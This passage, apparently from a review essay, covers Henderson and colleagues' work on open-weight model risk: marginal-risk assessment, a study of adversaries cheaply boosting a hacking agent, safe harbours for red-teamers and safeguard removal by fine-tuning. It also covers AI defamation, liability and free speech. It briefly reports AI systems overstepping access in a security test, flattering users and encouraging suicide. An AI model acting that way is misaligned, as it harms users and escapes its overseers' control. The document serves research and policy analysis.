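Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models, web search and other tools. A model that recites facts about a virus adds little if Wikipedia has the same facts. The framework has six steps, which the paper applies to sexual images of real people made without their consent:

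1. **Identify the threat and who would carry it out.** Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns. The software had already spread too widely to control.
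4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and novices can then use it easily. They can also get around its filters, and there were already real victims.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Nobody can stop the spread of general image models that run on a laptop or phone. Authorities and platforms can act against models made specially for this purpose and against people who distribute the images.
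6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing the old ones, and could share images on anonymous or encrypted services.

The paper concludes that open models add considerable risk here, but that they do not in the case of automated tools for finding security flaws. Attackers and defenders already had such tools, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. In reaching this conclusion, the team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since February 2024 that the assessment would need redoing.

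Kapoor and colleagues also rated seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. Four of the six, on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study did not compare the model's help with what was already on the internet. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step. It measured how common such images already were (less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined) and traced most of them to an openly available family of image models. An incomplete rating did not mean a study was wrong, and some of the seven were not designed to compare open models with closed ones.

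### The cost of waiting for evidence

Critics of evidence-first AI policy argue that it favours inaction, which is a serious objection to using marginal risk as a test for release. Much of the evidence of harm will appear only after release, when nobody can recall the weights, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they did not present it as a complete way to decide on releases. They treated missing evidence as a reason to do more research, not as proof that a model was safe. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, later offered a more practical reply, advising the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with specified thresholds and act when the risks became significant enough. But the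 agency also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and without that capacity its advice doesn't answer the objection.

Another difficulty is that each released model can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each make some attack 3% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each increase looks nearly harmless, but together they raise the success rate by about a third. The framework allows other baselines, so an assessor could avoid this by using a fixed one.

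### The "bubble" of risk

Assessors also have to decide which version of a model to test. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued that assessors should account for the improvements an adversary would have the resources to make. Henderson was the last of the paper's six authors. It concerns agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act over many steps.

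Let $S$ be an agent's success rate, $a$ a change to the model $\theta$ or the software around it, $c(a)$ the cost of that change and $B$ the adversary's budget. An ordinary test measures $S(\theta)$. The proposal amounts to estimating

$$\max_{a:\;c(a)\le B} S\big(a(\theta)\big).$$

*The "Bubble" of Risk* describes the improvements within an adversary's reach as a bubble around the model. The researchers limited the simulated adversary to eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36. The agent's success rate rose from 58% to more than 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The adversary had no access to a stronger model or outside information. The researchers excluded outside information partly because it would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself, which is what marginal risk measures.

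The test used only 36 exercises from a competition for high school students. Some of the improvement reflects extra attempts, because the starting figure counted only first attempts and the largest gains came when the agent could try again. Real attackers can often retry, for example on a program copied to their own computer, but a login page may lock them out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommended assessing the two situations separately and increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising. They also linked the bubble to negligence law, where it matters whether a developer could have foreseen a harmful modification.

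### A bare model against a whole system

In September 2025 Henderson published a post asking whether evaluations are fair to open-weight models when they compare a bare model with a whole system. The post followed Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted in *17th September 2025*, that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. Anthropic blamed the bugs alone, so the hardware and software that run a model can evidently change how good it seems.

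The same is true of open models. In a comparison that the programmer Simon Willison also reported, one open model scored 93.3% when hosted by six of the companies tested, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI. The lowest score may not be a fair comparison, since CompactifAI advertises compressed models. Even without it, the scores differ by 13 points, enough to change a model's place in a ranking.

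The right setup for a safety test depends on who is using the model. A company that hosts an open model can add filters, so testing the bare weights would make its service look less safe than it is. Someone planning a crime would run the model without filters, so a test for that threat should use the bare weights plus any improvements that person could afford.

### Protection for outside testers

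Researchers can test an open model on their own computers without asking anyone. Testing a closed one usually requires an account, which the company can suspend. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Most companies' terms of service prohibited much red teaming, which means probing a system to find harmful behaviour.

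Longpre and colleagues, with Henderson as last author, asked companies for two commitments:

- **Legal protection.** The company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US laws on computer hacking and on bypassing copyright protections. It would also waive any terms of service that prohibited the research, and it could not be the only judge of good faith.
- **Account protection.** The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer independent review of requests for access, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for anyone it had wrongly suspended.

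Protection would be open to any researcher who stayed within the agreed systems, respected users' privacy, avoided disrupting the service and reported flaws promptly, usually keeping the details confidential for 90 days. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so the group asked governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, protections of their own. To avoid favouritism, it suggested that universities or other trusted organisations decide who gets access.

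Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear.

### What is still missing

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Henderson and 21 co-authors listed 16 unsolved problems, grouped under training data, resistance to tampering, tests of tampering, staged release, and tracking models after release. Their warning that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds is more urgent in tone than the 2024 paper. As in *Self-Destructing Models*, the aim is to make tampering laborious rather than impossible.

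Developers rarely report how much training data they filtered out or what the filtering cost, so researchers can't easily explain why it worked in some models and apparently failed in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Nobody knows how well filtering could separate abilities that attackers and defenders both need, such as finding software flaws. It is also impossible to predict reliably whether a model will develop a dangerous ability from harmless data.

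It is also hard to find out where released models go and what people do with them. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Staged release would give developers a chance to find problems before they publish the weights.

Most developers don't do the testing either. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

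### The 2026 dispute

Open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* put the average gap at three months on Epoch's general index of model capability. The estimates depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

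Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which gives defenders some warning. The essay treats misuse by people as a greater danger than AI takeover. Because closed models usually reach a given level of skill months before open ones do, the added risk from an open model comes largely from losing the developer's monitoring and filters.

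In the summer of 2026, the US government completed a voluntary programme to review the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. It did not plan to publish the details, but insiders said the programme left out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The White House gave no reason. Tech Brew suggested that a review might seem pointless when anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the administration wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

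Industry had lobbied hard against restrictions. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Their argument was against prohibiting open weights, which is a separate issue from testing them.

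MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argued for including open-weight models in the government's review in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He pointed to Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which had altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he saw no reason that should exempt it from testing. He answered the objection that users can strip out safeguards by arguing that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. Henderson's experiments on GPT-3.5 support this, but a company can't recall published weights the way it can shut down a fine-tuning service.

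The bubble study suggests a better way to review a model's hacking ability. Testers can remove the safeguards first, so the review doesn't rely on them, and then measure what the model can do on a fixed budget. The 2024 paper gives open developers more support on what should happen after the test. In it, Kapoor and colleagues warned that these developers would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to comply with rules that make them responsible for what others do with their models.

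MacCarthy would ban models that fail the review. He argues that US law can reach the sites and cloud companies that most people use to get and run them. A ban could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model and make a foreign one harder to obtain, but it wouldn't remove copies people already had. He acknowledges that US law can't easily reach companies abroad, so he wants the United States to seek joint controls with China.

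## Liability, free speech and copyright for AI output

The law can deal with a dangerous model through testing before release or through lawsuits afterwards by people its output has harmed. In 2023, while still a student at Stanford, Henderson wrote two papers about such lawsuits with Mark Lemley, a law professor there. One covers when a company should be liable for what its model writes, and the other covers whether the US Constitution protects that writing.

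### One false accusation, four designs

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) opens with a false claim about Lemley. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The model may have connected him with the offence because he has written articles about trade secrets.

A court has to decide whether Section 230 blocks the suit before it asks whether such a statement is unlawful. The statute bars treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Someone defamed in a Facebook post therefore usually has to sue the person who wrote it. With a chatbot, who provided the accusation depends on how the system produces text. Henderson and colleagues analysed four designs in general terms, and the table applies their reasoning to the Lemley example.

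| Design | How it might accuse Lemley | Is the company immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model, trained only to predict text | Invents the accusation | Probably not, because the text is new |
| Quotes only | Copies an accusation from a web page | Probably, as with a search result |
| Retrieval-augmented (searches first, then writes an answer) | Repeats a source's accusation, or adds one of its own | Arguably for what it repeats, probably not for what it adds |
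| Trained on human feedback | Makes the accusation despite training on answers the company paid people to write | Less clear, because the company helped shape the answer |

Even the quotes-only design can lose its protection. Google once answered a search about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical site's list of things not to do. If a system took a sentence about a defendant from one of Lemley's articles and made it appear to describe Lemley, the excerpting would have created the falsehood. Retrieval is a harder case, because a court would have to work out which words came from which source. In one study the paper cites, AI search engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences.

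A company that pays people to teach its model caution makes the model safer but weakens its own claim to immunity under Section 230, while one that passes on horrific material word for word may keep its immunity. This is perverse, because Congress wrote Section 230 partly to stop the law from punishing services that tried to clean up their content. Henderson and colleagues suggest relying on a lesser-known part of the statute, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. Under their reading, an effort to remove falsehoods shouldn't make a company liable if it wouldn't otherwise have been, but they doubt that courts would extend this protection to answers a company has written itself.

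Two rulings that the same federal judge issued on the same day in March 2026 fit the analysis well. Both involved Facebook advertisements for a Chinese penny-stock fraud. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. The judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage, reasoning that the scammers inspired the wording but "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held Meta immune. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, notes that one could read *Bouck* as denying protection for new text a model writes but keeping it for text the model copies.

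*Bouck* is a weak precedent, however. The judge was assessing allegations, not evidence, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at this early stage. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims, but no wholesale retreat from the statute.

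### Three kinds of claim

If Section 230 doesn't apply, the plaintiff still has to show that the output broke a law. Henderson and colleagues examined three ways it could, chosen because they match what researchers look for when they red-team a model.

**Defamation** requires a false and damaging statement made to someone other than its subject. If Lemley asks ChatGPT about himself, the answer can't defame him, but if a colleague asks, it counts as published even though only one person saw it. The wording of the request also matters, because someone who asks for a story about a robbery by "Brian Lee" knows the result is fiction, while someone who asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed may believe the answer.

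**Speech integral to criminal conduct** falls outside the First Amendment, but plaintiffs seldom win on this ground. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a court let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader murdered three people. The publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals, a concession an AI company is very unlikely to make. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack just because they knew that the Islamic State used their services. Henderson and colleagues concluded that an AI company would be liable only in extreme cases, such as if its own staff knowingly trained the model to be better at helping criminals.

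In a pending suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

**Wrongful death** covers cases like that of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which his widow said had encouraged him. A Massachusetts court has upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who pressed her boyfriend by text message to kill himself, so words alone can be enough for liability. But plaintiffs struggle to prove that the words caused the death. Courts are also lenient about honest mistakes in print. One refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom encyclopedia that showed a deadly species as edible.

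### Whose state of mind?

Most of these claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person need only prove negligence. Henderson and colleagues say that AI has no state of mind. Courts therefore have to consider what people at the company knew or intended, but in most cases nobody there chose the statement or even saw it.

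AI companies know that their models sometimes make false statements about people, but courts have usually wanted more specific knowledge, such as awareness that a model keeps making a particular false claim about Lemley. The user who passes the claim on may not know it is false either, so it is possible that nobody is liable. The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for errors, because staff who study and correct them create evidence that the company knew about them.

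Henderson and colleagues found this troubling, but they didn't want to make companies pay for every error. No known technique prevents all false statements, so strict liability could drive useful models off the market. It could also lead companies to build models that produce only favorable statements about people, which wouldn't help someone trying to find out about a sexual predator. Blanket immunity, on the other hand, doesn't account for models writing new material, and it gives companies little legal reason to improve them.

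They proposed dropping the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation and asking instead whether the company had followed standard practices for reducing false statements. A company that followed them would get a safe harbour. The practices might include correcting persistent errors after a complaint, using retrieval or quotation where accuracy matters most, and limiting what a model says on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

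### What the courts did with defamation

The first major test came in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters in his defamation suit against OpenAI. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown negligence or actual malice, and he couldn't recover damages.

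The result supports the 2023 paper's prediction that public figures would struggle to prove malice. It is a weaker test of Henderson and colleagues' argument that a warning protects the company only if it actually makes the user understand that the output is untrue, because Riehl was unusually wary. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. A court might decide differently about someone who believed the accusation and acted on it.

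The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent just because it released a model it knew would make mistakes. Finding negligence would have required evidence of what a careful company does. Walters offered none, while OpenAI's expert called its efforts industry-leading. This is close to the standard Henderson and colleagues wanted, but their proposal has a weakness. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not. A safe harbour based on standard practices would need someone other than the leading companies to define them.

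Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, alleging that its AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. He lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had contested publication, malice and damages, but did not rely on Section 230 in its motion.

Starbuck's strongest point is that Google's legal department received two written complaints before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that these complaints might show that the people responsible knew of the problem and did nothing, which is the kind of specific knowledge that could create liability according to the 2023 paper. Nobody has yet shown the court what was in the complaints. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them.

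Some of Starbuck's other allegations are much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. Adams would not rule out, at this stage, that the AI could understand its own programming. Delaware's test at this point is only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. But a model can generate false admissions as easily as false accusations, so these admissions prove little unless Google's records confirm them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar chatbot claim and later dropped the case.

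### Whether the First Amendment protects AI output

A company whose Section 230 defense fails can still argue that the Constitution protects its model's output. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) concluded that it generally does, based on the rights of the AI program's creators and users rather than any rights of the program itself.

The company arguably speaks through its model, since it selects the training data and rewards certain answers, much as a newspaper owner hires reporters and sets policy. The three authors thought this a hard question, because the company neither writes nor foresees most of the output, and they preferred to base their argument on the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on foreign propaganda sent by post because it violated the rights of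 the Americans receiving it. Readers likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, although he is dead and has no rights. If a state banned AI output that criticised the government, the ban would keep citizens from arguments they might find persuasive, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Users also have a right to speak, and many use AI to draft what they will publish. Volokh and colleagues compared this with filming the police. Courts protect filming because people can show others the recording, even though the camera itself doesn't speak.

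Protection would have limits. Advertising already gets less of it, and laws requiring AI companies to disclose certain facts might survive because disclosure helps the same listeners whose rights are at stake. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, adds that the established exceptions, including those for defamation and speech integral to crime, would still apply. The two 2023 papers are therefore compatible. A legislature couldn't ban a chatbot's political opinions, but Lemley could still sue over a false accusation.

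The law professor Peter Salib (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is thereby communicating anything. He worries that if output counts as protected speech, safety laws restricting what models may produce could face the strictest constitutional review, and *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) warns that the consequences for humanity "could be dire". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) directly disputes the argument about listeners, reasoning that hearing a tree fall doesn't make the crash speech, because speech requires an intention to communicate.

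There is a real gap in the precedents here. Foreign governments, corporations and dead philosophers may lack some rights, but in each case a person meant something by the words. Volokh and colleagues are asking courts to extend the rule to words that perhaps nobody meant. Their best reason is practical: without some protection, a government could censor a source that many people now use to learn about politics. Salib's concern is also practical, but the exceptions partly address it, because a law aimed at help with a specific crime is much more likely to be upheld than one aimed at opinions.

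Courts have so far avoided deciding whether AI output is speech. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. In the suit that followed, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case went forward, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who thought it significant that the company had not used Section 230 as a defence.

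### When someone else has removed the safeguard

None of these rulings involved a model that an outsider had altered. Such alterations will be common with open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

Henderson and colleagues discussed a person who uses an elaborate prompt to make a model produce abuse, then uses the model to bully people online. A court might treat this as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the original developer of responsibility. The more someone changes a model, by prompting or fine-tuning, the stronger the case for holding that person liable. Intent is also easier to prove against someone who has trained a model specifically to do harm. A website that merely hosts another company's model probably has Section 230 immunity, though the model's creator may not.

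Negligence leaves the developer more exposed, because a plaintiff can argue that reasonable precautions would have prevented the misuse. Research on removing safeguards helps the plaintiff by making tampering foreseeable. It also helps the developer, because if no available safeguard would have stopped the attacker, leaving one out didn't cause the harm. The plaintiff would then have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. A developer who had advertised a safeguard as tamper-resistant would be in a worse position if simple fine-tuning removed it. Suing over open models is also difficult in practice, because the person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money.

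### Copyright

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright claims, which creates what Henderson and colleagues call a Catch-22. A system that quotes its sources closely has the best chance of immunity from defamation claims but the worst chance of defending itself against copyright claims.

The defence to a copyright claim would be fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson, Li and colleagues argued that developers can't rely on it. Training on copyrighted work may be fair use, but the defence weakens when a model's output closely resembles a work and competes with it in the market. They recommended technical measures to make such output less likely, and suggested that the law might offer a safe harbour to developers who use strong measures.

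Later studies from Henderson's group showed how difficult it is to prevent models from producing copyrighted material. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested instructions, output filters and unlearning, and found that no method did well on every measure. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024) found that image generators could draw Mario from generic words such as "videogame" and "plumber", even when the prompt didn't name him.

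Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 left open how the law treats a model that reproduces its training data. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude reproduced their books for its users. A judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore shows that the way a company acquires its data can be very expensive.

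### Law as a source of rules for models

Henderson has also used the law as a guide to building models. Developers have to decide what private or offensive material to remove from training data, and have often improvised the rules. Courts and agencies have made similar choices for much longer, for example by sealing some records and replacing names with initials in sensitive cases. In *Pile of Law* (2022), Henderson, Krass and colleagues collected 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text, drew lessons from these practices for filtering data, and proposed that models could learn some of the rules from the documents themselves.

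Developers now also train models on principles written in ordinary language, which different readers may interpret differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues, including Henderson, borrowed two remedies from law. One is to rewrite an ambiguous rule until readers disagree less about it, as an agency might revise a regulation. The other is to keep the rule as written and give readers instructions for interpreting it, like the canons of interpretation judges use. The team tested both on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, with a panel of language models as the readers. Each remedy made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent, though a panel can still agree on a bad reading. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) extends the approach and proposes that developers draw on the content of laws, methods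 of legal interpretation and the structure of legal institutions.
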